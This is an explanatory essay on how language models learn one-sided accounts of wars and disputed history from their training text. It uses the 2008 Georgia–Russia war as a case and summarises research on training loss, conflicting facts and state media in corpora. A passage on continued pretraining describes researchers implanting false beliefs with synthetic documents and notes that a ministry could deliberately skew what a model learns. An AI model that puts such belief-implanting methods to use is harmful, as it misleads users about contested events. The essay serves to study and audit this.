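# How language models absorb one-sided accounts of wars and disputed history from their training text

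## How a language model learns from text, and what makes a claim contested

A language model is a computer program that learns to write from an enormous quantity of text, called its training corpus. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people increasingly ask them about wars and disputed history. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites a survey in which 10% of respondents had used an AI chatbot for news in the previous week. Text about a war seldom comes equally from every side. One party may control its broadcasters, write in a more widely read language, or outlast the other. A corpus is one-sided when it includes one party's account and the others are rare or absent. A model that learns from such a corpus may state that party's justifications as fact.

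The same thing happens to people. In August 2008 Georgia and Russia fought a five-day war that began around South Ossetia, a Russian-backed breakaway region of Georgia. *Points of view* (Comai, 2009) reported that the main Russian television channels carried only the Russian version, in which Georgia had attacked to carry out ethnic cleansing and Russia had stepped in to stop a genocide. When the Levada Center, a Moscow polling organisation, polled Russians between 15 and 18 August, 5% held Russia responsible for the war. The poll cannot prove that television caused this opinion, but those channels were the only source of news for much of the public. A viewer in Tbilisi, the Georgian capital, would have answered very differently but had as little chance to check, because Russian channels and websites were blocked, as a Georgian student recounted in The Vienna Review's *Propaganda War* (2008).

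Suppose a reader who has seen only pro-government Moscow newspapers and a model trained only on those newspapers are both asked what caused the war. Their answers would probably look much alike. But the reader, unlike the model, also knows who owns the papers, may have a cousin in Tbilisi, and remembers earlier official announcements that turned out to be false. Models trained on similarly limited sources exist for older periods. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from historical text with a cutoff in 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which covers models trained only on old Polish texts, describes such a model's factual world and its gaps as those of its sources. Commercial chatbots learn from far broader corpora, so for them the question is how much of the text leans one way and at what stage of training it appears.

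### Where one side's account can enter

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the result of the one before. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents this sequence for a family of open models. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives passages from sources such as web text, code and scientific literature, and predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. After each round of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation slightly more likely. The team's largest model went through 15.1 trillion tokens in this stage, which gave it most of its knowledge. Pretraining does not check whether a passage is true. If ten thousand articles give one death toll and a few dozen give the corrected one, the uncorrected figure is the more likely continuation.

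In continued pretraining, someone trains an existing model on a chosen set of documents, using the same next-word exercise as before. Developers often do this before release and call it mid-training, though the term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text for this stage. Much smaller amounts can also work. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught a finished model single false claims with 40,000 synthetic documents mixed into as many ordinary web pages. Whoever picks the documents decides whose account the model learns from. A ministry could favor one side's account deliberately, and a company could do so unknowingly by licensing a newspaper archive.

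Post-training shapes how the model answers users. People or programs write example answers, or score the model's own attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. This stage can teach a model to write "according to Moscow", to decline a question, or to treat one side's vocabulary as correct. It uses much less text than pretraining. For the open model OLMo 3, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists a pretraining corpus of 4.05 terabytes and a first post-training set of 3 gigabytes. The study also found that political stances were already present in most models before post-training and persisted through it. However, it asked about eight broad policy issues, such as welfare, migration and foreign policy, rather than particular wars, and the link it found between corpus and model is a correlation.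 The result is therefore only indirect evidence that a war narrative would also survive post-training.

Retrieval doesn't change the model itself. When a user asks a question, the system finds documents, usually by web search, and gives them to the model to use in its answer. A model trained on balanced text can still give one side's account if the top search results all come from that side, and good search results can make up for one-sided training text. Users often can't tell from the answer alone whether its slant or balance came from the training text or the search results.

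### Four kinds of statement in one war

Accounts of a war mix claims about what happened, what caused it, what was legal and what was morally justified, and evidence settles some of these much better than others. The 2008 war in Georgia is a good test case because the European Union commissioned an inquiry that addressed all four kinds of claim. That inquiry, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Conflict in Georgia (2009), sent questionnaires to all the parties and visited the sites.

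Facts about events include who crossed the border, who fired and how many died. The Mission found that open hostilities began with a massive Georgian artillery attack on Tskhinvali, the main town of South Ossetia, on the night of 7 to 8 August. Georgia said it was countering a Russian invasion already under way, but the Mission did not find enough evidence of a large-scale incursion before 8 August. Russia said its forces had entered and opened fire at 14:30 that day. The Mission thought the Russian air force had probably begun operations that morning, and that some Russian troops other than peacekeepers were probably in South Ossetia before 14:30. Russian officials first spoke of about 2,000 dead civilians in South Ossetia, but the figure later fell to 162. The Mission could not determine whether Georgian troops had attacked the Russian peacekeepers' compound, as Russia claimed, or had only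 returned fire from it, as Georgia replied, because it had no independent reports.

Records can settle less about causes. The Mission pointed to years of provocations and threats, Russia's coercive treatment of a small neighbour, and that neighbour's habit of overplaying its hand, and concluded that overall responsibility could not rest with one side alone. Documents can establish that each of these things happened, but not how much each contributed, because that depends on an estimate of what would have happened without it. The passage of time does not reliably resolve such disputes either. *Guilt or Responsibility* describes the argument over who caused the First World War as one of the most protracted controversies of modern history, and according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, each consensus in more than a century of debate has been short-lived.

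Legal judgements apply a rule to facts, so they can be firm where both are clear. The Mission held that the shelling of Tskhinvali was unlawful because it was neither necessary nor proportionate, even as a reply to attacks on Georgian villages. It found that Russian force to defend the peacekeepers would be legal but that much of the later advance went far beyond defence, though it admitted that the line between the two is hard to draw. It rejected the charge that Georgia had committed genocide, which requires proof of specific intent, and found signs that South Ossetian forces or irregular groups had ethnically cleansed Georgians. Parties can also agree on where soldiers were stationed and disagree on whether that amounts to occupation. In extracts from the inquiry republished by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Georgia describes South Ossetia and Abkhazia, its other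 breakaway region, as occupied. Russia answers that its roughly 7,450 soldiers there could not control 12,500 square kilometres.

Moral justifications assert that the force was right, or at least had to be used. Evidence can test their factual premises. The claim that Russia was right to intervene because it stopped a genocide is weakened once the allegation of genocide turns out to be unfounded. The remaining question is one of values. Two people can accept every finding of fact and still disagree over whether Georgia had the right aim, if one ranks a state's territorial integrity above a minority's wish to leave it and the other does the reverse. *Georgia started it* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2009) judged that the inquiry had left largely unresolved which side held the moral high ground.

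A contested claim, then, is one on which informed people disagree after weighing the available evidence or the values at stake. A denied fact is a claim that the evidence settles but that one party to the conflict rejects. Both governments supplied candidates in 2008. Georgia maintained that it had fired its GRAD rockets only at strictly military targets, while international observers and other independent sources confirmed massive shelling of other parts of Tskhinvali. Russia denied using cluster munitions, against several independent reports that included one by a Dutch commission of inquiry. (The Mission itself wrote more cautiously of "some indications" in the Russian case, so that one sits nearer the border.)

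A party's denial does not by itself make a claim contested, because any government could then turn a massacre into an open question by denying it. The two categories also don't match the four kinds of statement neatly. The shooting at the peacekeepers' compound is a matter of event but remains contested because there is too little evidence, while the genocide charge is a legal matter on which the inquiry gave a clear answer. The weak point of the definition is the word "informed", since somebody has to decide whose disagreement counts. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) paired a factual account with a revisionist one for each of 500 disputed events, and they concede that the consensus among historians can shift and that some of their own labels are open to dispute. A chatbot that sorts claims wrongly either takes a side, by presenting a contested claim as settled,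 or creates false balance, by presenting a denied fact as contested.

### One-sidedness without a false sentence

False statements, such as the figure of 2,000 dead, are the easiest form of one-sidedness to recognise. Comai gives a Georgian counterpart, in which international media, including Reuters and CNN, passed on the news that Russian aircraft were "intensively bombing Tbilisi". This was a clear exaggeration, although the Russian air force did strike targets in and around the city.

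Text can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Russian television repeatedly showed the same wrecked buildings in Tskhinvali. Georgian broadcasters reported real Russian air strikes and read out supportive remarks by foreign politicians. The *Los Angeles Times* headline "Georgia started it" fits the inquiry's finding about the first night's shelling, but only the article underneath reports that the inquiry also blamed Russia for provoking the conflict and escalating the fighting.

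An account can also be one-sided because of what it omits, which leaves no statement to check. The two students who described the coverage for The Vienna Review each noticed omissions in their own country's media. One recalled that Georgian media showed no dead or wounded Georgian soldiers, and the other that Russian television didn't mention the Georgian civilians killed by Russian bombs. These are two viewers' recollections, not a count of broadcasts, but they illustrate a problem for anyone cleaning a corpus. A fact-checker who goes through it sentence by sentence will remove the false statements but leave the selection of facts and the omissions unchanged.

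Models' answers can also mislead by playing down or omitting facts. In the test by Ortu and colleagues, 54.5% of the GPT-4.1-mini answers that strayed from the factual account softened or left out the worst of what had happened, while only 0.8% endorsed the revisionist version outright.

### Measuring what a model accepts

Saying that a model "accepts as true" that Russia stopped a genocide can mean several things. In the weakest sense, the model repeats the claim, for instance when a user asks for the Russian position. This shows little more than that the claim appeared in the training text or the prompt. It is more serious if the model, when asked what happened, states the claim as fact without attributing it to Russian officials. In the strongest sense, the model uses the claim in further reasoning. When asked whether the intervention was lawful, for example, it bases its answer on the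 alleged genocide even though the question never mentioned one.

Slocum and colleagues make this last sense one test of belief depth, their term for how far a claim that researchers have trained into a model is used in reasoning, survives challenge and resembles real knowledge inside the model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) defend applying the word "belief" to highly capable models on practical grounds, because a single degree of belief, inferred from a model's past answers, helps predict its answers to new prompts.

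Researchers usually look for such acceptance with an audit, in which they ask a model a fixed set of questions and score its answers. Chupilkin asked three models, in 112 languages, to rate their agreement with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, half framed as pro-Russian and half as pro-Ukrainian. The statements are mostly about motives, responsibility and justification, and the labels describe which side a statement supports, not whether it is true. The scores can therefore show that a model leans toward one side, but showing that it is wrong requires other evidence.

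The main weakness of any audit is that its results depend on the questions and formats the auditors chose. Ortu and colleagues tested models on the same events in eleven formats, and social media posts and museum labels departed from the factual account more often than fact-checks or history textbooks did. An audit of textbook passages alone would have made the models look better. Auditors also can't tell from a score where a slant came from, and Chupilkin states that the Ukraine study did not trace any narrative through training data.

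Audits produce far more answers than people can read, so researchers often use a second language model, called a model judge, to score them. The main weakness of this method is that the judge learned from much the same kind of text and may share the slant it is supposed to detect. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges gave a deliberately balanced answer an average score of 15.5, compared with 50.1 for a clearly left-leaning answer and −62.3 for a clearly right-leaning one. Judges also disagree with each other. Of the three that Ortu and colleagues used, one placed 8.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers outside the factual account, while another placed 28.2% of the same answers there. All three agreed on which model was best and which was worst, so rankings deserve more trust than percentages.

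Researchers have several ways to check a judge. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested whether a Gemini model favoured its own answers, and it graded them very slightly lower than two other judges did. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of country bias in international conflicts, added a second judge from a different developer and hid the countries' names, and its main conclusions held. But *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that agreement between related models is not independent verification. Comparing judges with one another also would not reveal a slant shared by all the available models. The remaining check is to compare the judges with human readers. Ortu and colleagues had five people grade thirty of the many thousands of answers, and the judges' majority verdict matched the human majority 86.2% of the time.

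## Why consistent one-sided text is learned as if it were true

A short calculation shows what pretraining does to the weaker side of a dispute.

### What the training loss rewards

Suppose 100 passages in a corpus open with the same words, such as "The war began when". Sixty continue with account A and 40 with account B. Let p be the probability that the model gives to A after those words, which leaves 1 − p for B. For each passage, training charges a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real continuation. This penalty is zero if the model was certain of the right words, and it grows without limit as their probability approaches zero. The average penalty over the 100 passages is the training loss:

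L(p) = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

The slope of the loss is −0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.6. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is the only minimum. The loss there is 0.673, compared with 0.693 for a model that splits its probability evenly and 0.984 for one that gives A 90%, so overstating the majority this much raises the loss more than ignoring it does. The same steps work for any split, and the best p always equals A's share of the passages, even if A is made up.

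The model has learned the split correctly so far, and the distortion comes when it answers. A model that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities will produce B 40% of the time, but one that always gives the most likely answer will produce A every time, even though only 60% of the passages support it. Either way, someone who asks once gets one account, with no sign that the training text was divided.

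With 95 passages for A and 5 for B, the best p is 0.95. A model that always gives its most likely answer would still answer A, as it would at 60 to 40. But a user who asks repeatedly is now much less likely to see B. Ten random draws would include B at least once in 99.4% of cases at 60 to 40, but in only 40% of cases at 95 to 5. The model still learns what B's account contains from the five passages, so a user who knows to ask for it may get it.

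When the split is 100 to 0, the loss is −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1 because there is no second term that grows. The training text also lacks the names, dates and arguments that B's account would have supplied. If a user asks for B's view, the model has to piece it together from similar disputes or from whatever A's texts quote in order to rebut it.

The calculation assumes that all the passages share an opening and that the model has the capacity and training time to fit them. Real passages differ in language, outlet and style, and a model can learn a different split for each. The calculation also counts every copy, so a news agency report reprinted by fifty sites weighs fifty times as much as an eyewitness account on one site, unless the developer removes duplicates.

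### Two conflicting facts in one model

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to the 50–50 case. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 invented people, and for 1,000 of them added a second biography that named a different university or employer. They then continued pretraining four small models on the whole set. The models had between 1.2 and 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

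When the researchers prompted GPT-2 XL, the oldest of the four models, to complete a sentence about where a person had studied or worked, it gave one version an average probability of 0.43 and the other 0.41. In the other three models, the two probabilities were even closer. This is roughly what the loss calculation predicts, with some probability going to other words. Small changes in wording could change which version was more probable. Across five phrasings of the same prompt, each version was the more probable one at least once for 49% of the people in GPT-2 XL, and for 65 to 69% in the other models.

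Pham and colleagues also trained comparison models without the second biographies, and extracted a provisional prediction at each layer, or stage of processing. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty fell similarly in both versions until layer 40. After that, the model with conflicting biographies became less certain, while the comparison model kept becoming more certain. Like the comparison model, a model trained on a one-sided corpus has stored nothing that competes with the single account, so a developer who searched its layers for signs of a dispute would probably find none.

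It is less clear how far this applies to real disputes. The models went through the biographies 20 to 40 times, which is very different from encountering a claim on scattered web pages. Conflicts about real people and events were also harder to manipulate. By strengthening selected components, the researchers could switch the answer in 84 to 99% of cases for invented people but only 48 to 78% for real subjects. They attribute this to the uncontrolled mix of earlier text about those subjects. They found no sign of a general mechanism for settling conflicts, and suggest that separate pathways hold the two facts and that the prompt determines which one the model gives.

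### Random errors and consistent false rules

The loss calculation gives a true account no advantage over a false one. Training might still favor true accounts in practice, if correct answers are consistent with each other in a way that errors aren't. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. In one corpus the errors were random. In the other, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

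The usual way to score such a model is to compare the correct answer with one wrong answer and see which gets more probability. Krestnikov points out that this flatters the model. Suppose it gives half its probability to the correct answer and spreads the other half over ten possible errors. The correct answer then wins every comparison by 50% to 5%, although the model is exactly as likely to be wrong as right. The latest version of the study therefore uses a different measure:

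share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false))

The sum covers every wrong answer the error generator could have produced for that problem. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct answer's share against random errors | Correct answer's share against a consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
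| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Against random errors, the largest of these models assigned the correct answer a probability of 59.0%, nine points more than the answer's frequency would explain. The figure was almost the same (59.4%) with a separate corpus. The usual comparison would have given 87.4%. Models as small as the others assign some probability to strings they have never seen, so their low figures don't show a preference for errors. In a related test, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained only on correct solutions scored just 64.1%.

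The correct answer had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any model size. The scores fall slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Scores ranged from 46.7 to 49.3% among solutions of equal length. The contrast with random errors held in much larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, where the correct answer's share was 54.5 to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7% against a consistent rule.

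When nothing else separated the two systems, the models favored the more common one. When Krestnikov used 60 consistently wrong solutions for every 40 correct ones, the smallest model ranked the wrong solution higher in 72% of pairs. At 80 to 20, it did so in 90%. Random errors had much less effect, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer made up only 20% of the training solutions, but an 86-million-parameter model still assigned it 36.1% of the probability.

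Consistency helped most of the false rules, but one consistent false rule still lost to the truth. That rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct answer won against it 55.6% of the time at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this.

The title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov has since withdrawn. The first version of the study argued that training favours whichever set of answers can be described most briefly. Correct algebra and a single false rule can both be described briefly, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one at a time. Krestnikov tested this by replacing the one false rule with two, assigned to problems at random, which makes the errors harder to describe. The result on the usual comparison rose from 47% to 79%, as the theory predicted. But the correct answer's share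 of probability barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and the apparent effect had come from splitting the wrong answers.

Another experiment used a single false rule that relied on 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers. If longer descriptions put errors at a disadvantage, the correct share should have risen steadily as the rule required more numbers. Instead, it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. Krestnikov now describes compression as the motivation for the work rather than a mechanism the experiments measured.

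When the larger models could predict the wrong answer from the problem, their share of correct answers dropped to between 43.1 and 44.7%. The correct answer was still more likely than that wrong one, and the data can't show whether the models had moved towards the false system or had only become less sure of the right answer.

### From arithmetic to politics

Unlike rumours, a coordinated war narrative follows a pattern, so it is more like a consistent rule than a set of random errors. Someone who watched Russian television in August 2008 could soon predict how it would explain the next incident, because each report fitted the same story of Georgian aggression and Russian rescue. Krestnikov similarly concludes that coordinated errors would slip past training-data filters that rely on errors being diverse.

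The study's closest test to ordinary prose used 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and applied the same swaps throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered text ranked the original higher in only 46 to 49% of pairs.

This is still an analogy. Krestnikov tested no political text, makes no claims about commercial models, and lists fields with competing systems of real-world knowledge as an open question. A false account of a war also has to coexist with material its authors don't control, such as hospital records, satellite images and the other side's obituaries, which could weaken it. When Krestnikov added cross-checks with other tasks to problems solved by a false rule, the share of pairs in which the smallest model ranked the correct solution higher rose from 47.2% to 70.9%, although only the cruder comparison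 is available for that experiment. Official stories also change, as the Russian figure of 2,000 dead did, which makes them less like a rule.

The problem is also worse in war than in algebra, where there is one correct answer and the errors scatter. In wartime, independent reporters can easily arrive at different death tolls while a ministry repeats one number. Suppose 60 passages give six independent estimates, ten passages each, and 40 passages repeat the official figure. Most of the text contradicts the ministry, but the official figure is still the most likely single answer, at 40% against 10% for each independent estimate. A model that always gives its most likely answer will therefore repeat the official figure every time. This follows from the counts alone, without assuming that consistent text has any special advantage.

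Two governments may also each maintain a consistent narrative. If the arithmetic result applies here, a model should learn the narrative with more text as if it were true, whichever is more accurate. A more direct test is to train a model on real political text, as researchers have done with Chinese state-coordinated media.

### Frequent words and kinds of author

The loss calculation describes an ideal learner. Real models may take shortcuts, and one of the simplest is to associate words that often appear together. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested this on open models trained on the Pile, a corpus anyone can search. They asked the models to complete simple facts, then counted how many documents in the corpus contained both the subject and each possible answer.

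GPT-J was the largest of the open models, at 6 billion parameters. When it got a fact wrong, 38% of its wrong answers appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. For facts whose subject and right answer appeared together least often, the figure was 95%. For instance, when asked who owned Bell Labs, the model answered Google, which appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, instead of Nokia, which appeared with it in 1,744. Larger models and further training on facts raised overall accuracy, but facts with rare pairings remained the hardest to recall. These are correlations, and the right answer is usually also the common one. Picking the answer that appeared most often with the subject, from a list of suitable answers, recovered about 60% of the facts, as many as GPT-J did.

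Newer models still show the effect of frequency. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of how well 38 models recall scholarly references, reports that recall improves with model size and with the amount of training text on a topic. But a model can fail to recall something it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts tested, yet failed to produce 26 to 34% of them when answering directly. Letting the models reason first cut the failures to 11 or 12%. So a modern chatbot may well have stored the minority account when the split in its training text is 95 to 5, even if it has trouble recalling it, but not when the split is 100 to 0.

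Another explanation starts from the fact that knowing what kind of person or institution wrote an article helps a model predict the next word. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group writers with shared features into "personas", and use these groups to tell true statements from false ones in new contexts.

In a simple case with only two kinds of author, the probability of account A is a weighted average:

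P(A | prompt) = P(ministry | prompt) × P(A | ministry) + P(independent | prompt) × P(A | independent)

If ministry outlets always give account A and independent ones never do, the model's answer depends entirely on which kind of author the prompt suggests. A neutral question might produce the overall 60–40 split, while one phrased like a press release would push the probability of A towards 1.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed one way a model could learn to separate truth from falsehood. They trained a very simple model on text in which true statements appeared next to other true ones, and false statements next to other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate the two kinds of text, which helped it predict what came next. This mechanism may fail on state media. A government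 newspaper prints a one-sided account of a war alongside accurate football scores and weather reports, so a model could group the account with reliable text.

A model might also give more weight to a source when other text agrees with it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on conflicting facts about 1,000 invented people, written in different styles with equal numbers of passages in each. The model gave more probability to the newspaper-style version than to the social-media version in 60.7% of cases, and Chinese models also favored the newspaper style.

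The researchers then attributed facts to invented newspapers and made most of the other text agree with one group of them. The model went on to favour that group's claims about people for whom it had no other evidence. Developers could use this effect to train a model to trust reliable sources, but reliability here only means agreement with most of the text. In a corpus written mostly by one side, that side's newspapers would count as reliable.

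The word-frequency and author-type explanations both predict that a model trained on a completely one-sided corpus will state the only account it has. Their predictions differ when the corpus includes some text from the other side. If a model relies on which words appear together, even a thousand articles disputing the claim that Russia stopped a genocide in 2008 would strengthen the link between Russia, Georgia and genocide. If it tracks authors, it should learn that one kind of writer makes the claim and another rejects it, and its answer should shift with the style of the question. Pham and colleagues varied the phrasing of their prompts but didn't test different kinds of author, so the flips they saw don't show which explanation is right.

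The two explanations also make different predictions when a few newspapers contradict many anonymous posts. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting documents and found that the models favored claims from governments and newspapers over claims from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. The documents were in the prompt, so the result bears more directly on retrieval than on training. Li and colleagues did not test how many casual posts it would take to outweigh a newspaper in training. Both explanations predict that a model will absorb a state news agency's account, because the agency's reports are formal and correctly spelled, and other outlets reprint them in bulk.

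## How much one-sided political text training corpora contain

The training loss on a disputed question depends on how the passages about that question divide between the sides, so one side's share of the whole corpus is a poor guide to what a model will learn. Most web text has nothing to do with politics, so a government could supply less than 1% of a corpus and still supply much of the text in it about that government's leaders or wars.

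Companies such as OpenAI don't disclose their training data, so researchers count one-sided text in open corpora. Most of these corpora derive from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Researchers then look for indirect signs that commercial models learned from similar text.

### Scripted news in a Chinese corpus

The most detailed count concerns China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open training corpus with almost 190 million Chinese documents, for wording that matched two collections of state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government has scripted or selected. The first collection held about 531,000 articles that party-owned and commercial newspapers printed between 2012 and 2022, and that an earlier study had linked to central government scripts. The second held about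 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political doctrine of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

The search compared documents by their five-word sequences and scored each pair from 0, for no sequences in common, to 1, for identical sequences. The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match, because web pages also contain menus and advertisements, which lower the score even when the main text is copied. Two assistants read a sample of pairs. Among the weakest matches, which scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that in 85.6% of pairs one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant put the figure at 94.8%.

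In all, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus, shared wording with state-coordinated news. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, it stayed close to the average.

Waight and colleagues describe the total as about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That comparison is uneven because it counts a script wherever its wording appears but a Wikipedia article only if it comes from Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, they matched 0.13% of the corpus, which lowers the ratio to about 12. This figure is fairer, since the two source collections were of similar size.

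Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, though this was higher than the 7.64% share among all Chinese documents in the corpus. The ten sites with the most matches included Xinhua, the state news agency, and a site owned by the Communist Party's Beijing committee, but also a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The ten together supplied only about 21,000 of the 3.1 million matches. A developer who removed every government and news site on the researchers' list would keep almost 88% of the matching documents, some of which may come from official sites the list missed.

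Most of the matching pages share only some passages with a script. Some come from newspapers that had to carry the script, but the researchers think more of them match because standard official wording has spread across the Chinese internet. If models do group text by kind of author, this copying also makes the source harder to identify, because wording that appears on thousands of unrelated sites will look less like one institution's position and more like common usage.

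The count has errors in both directions. A page that quotes a script to criticise it would also match, while the search can't detect articles that censors removed or that editors never wrote. The political keywords covered leaders, institutions and the economy, so the 24% figure is not an estimate for any particular war.

### What a completed phrase proves

The training corpora behind ChatGPT and Claude, unlike CulturaX, are not open, so Waight and colleagues tested these models indirectly. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most characteristic of state-coordinated news, and about as many characteristic of the rest of CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. A continuation counted as memorised if changing less than 40% of its characters would turn it into the original.

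The five models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The researchers ran the test in January 2025 on models that are now old, but the project's website has results from the same test on newer ones.

If a model reproduces a ten-word ending almost exactly, the wording was probably in its training text, because the ending could have taken so many other forms. Failure to reproduce it is much weaker evidence that the wording was absent. Models can reproduce only a small part of their training text, about 1% in one estimate for GPT-J, so a model that completes only a few per cent of the passages could still have been trained on a lot of such material.

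The test is weaker for stock phrases. Several of the completed state phrases were party slogans, such as the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences", which a model could have learned from almost any official document. The ordinary phrases had the same problem, since many were disclaimers that a website did not endorse the articles it reprinted. The researchers estimated, however, that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones.

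A second test used three-sentence passages chosen at random from 6,499 articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day. The models completed 37 different passages, and Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of the 50 successful completions. One passage reported the exact interest rates that China's central bank set in May 2015, which a model could not have worked out from slogans. Xi's messages of condolence after an airliner fire in Moscow and the explosion in Beirut are less convincing evidence of memorization, because the messages share most of their wording and a model might have learned the template and filled in the rest.

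Together the two tests make it very likely that these models were trained on Chinese state-coordinated text. They don't show how much of this text the training data contained, or whether it came from the newspapers themselves or from copies elsewhere. Completing a phrase also doesn't mean that a model's answers will agree with it. Waight and colleagues tested the effect on answers separately, by training a model further on scripted news and by questioning commercial models in different languages.

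### State media from 136 countries

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extended the count beyond China. They started from State Media Monitor, a database that rates media companies by their funding, ownership and editorial control. Their definition of "state media" covers the BBC as well as RT, the Russian state's international broadcaster. They asked a language model for each outlet's web address and checked the answers by hand. They then extracted all pages from those sites that appeared in two open corpora, FineWeb for English and FineWeb-2 for other languages. After dropping countries and languages with very few pages, they had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

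Many of these articles are repeats. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl of the web but not between crawls, because models trained on fully deduplicated text had performed worse. Keeping only one copy per web address would reduce the number of English articles from 79 million to 21 million. Because models train on every copy, an English state media article has, on average, almost four times the weight it would have if it appeared once.

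State media make up very little of the English corpus, 0.36% of pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Within that small share, the proportion from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%, mostly because independent public broadcasters fell from 0.22% of all English pages to about 0.01%. Controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. The number of controlled pages more than doubled around 2016, but the steep climb in their proportion after 2024 came mainly from independent outlets blocking the programs that collect web pages.

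The choice of ratings year also affects the result. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and State Media Monitor had just reclassified the US agency behind Voice of America as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%. The dataset leaves out most private newspapers and broadcasters, so these figures don't describe news as a whole.

The shares are much larger in some smaller languages:

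| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 222,000 | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
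| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Most of the remaining Uyghur and Belarusian state media pages come from unrated outlets. The Uyghur figure alone doesn't show which government's account those pages carry.

The Chinese figure of 0.2% is far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different corpora and lists of outlets. Li and colleagues also counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, so they missed any copies of official wording elsewhere, which may be most of them. The figures for the other languages in the table may also be too low for this reason.

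### Rival accounts of Crimea

To compare narratives, Li and colleagues took about 247,000 articles from controlled Russian outlets and 22,000 from controlled Ukrainian ones, and used language models to extract the factual claims. In English, the Russian outlets published about fifty times as many articles as the Ukrainian ones. When the researchers grouped the English claims into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 contained only Russian claims. Russian outlets covered the whole world, including the civil war in Libya and Edward Snowden's asylum, while Ukrainian outlets wrote mostly about Ukraine. In the two countries' own languages, coverage was much more even, and 236 of 247 topics contained claims from both sides.

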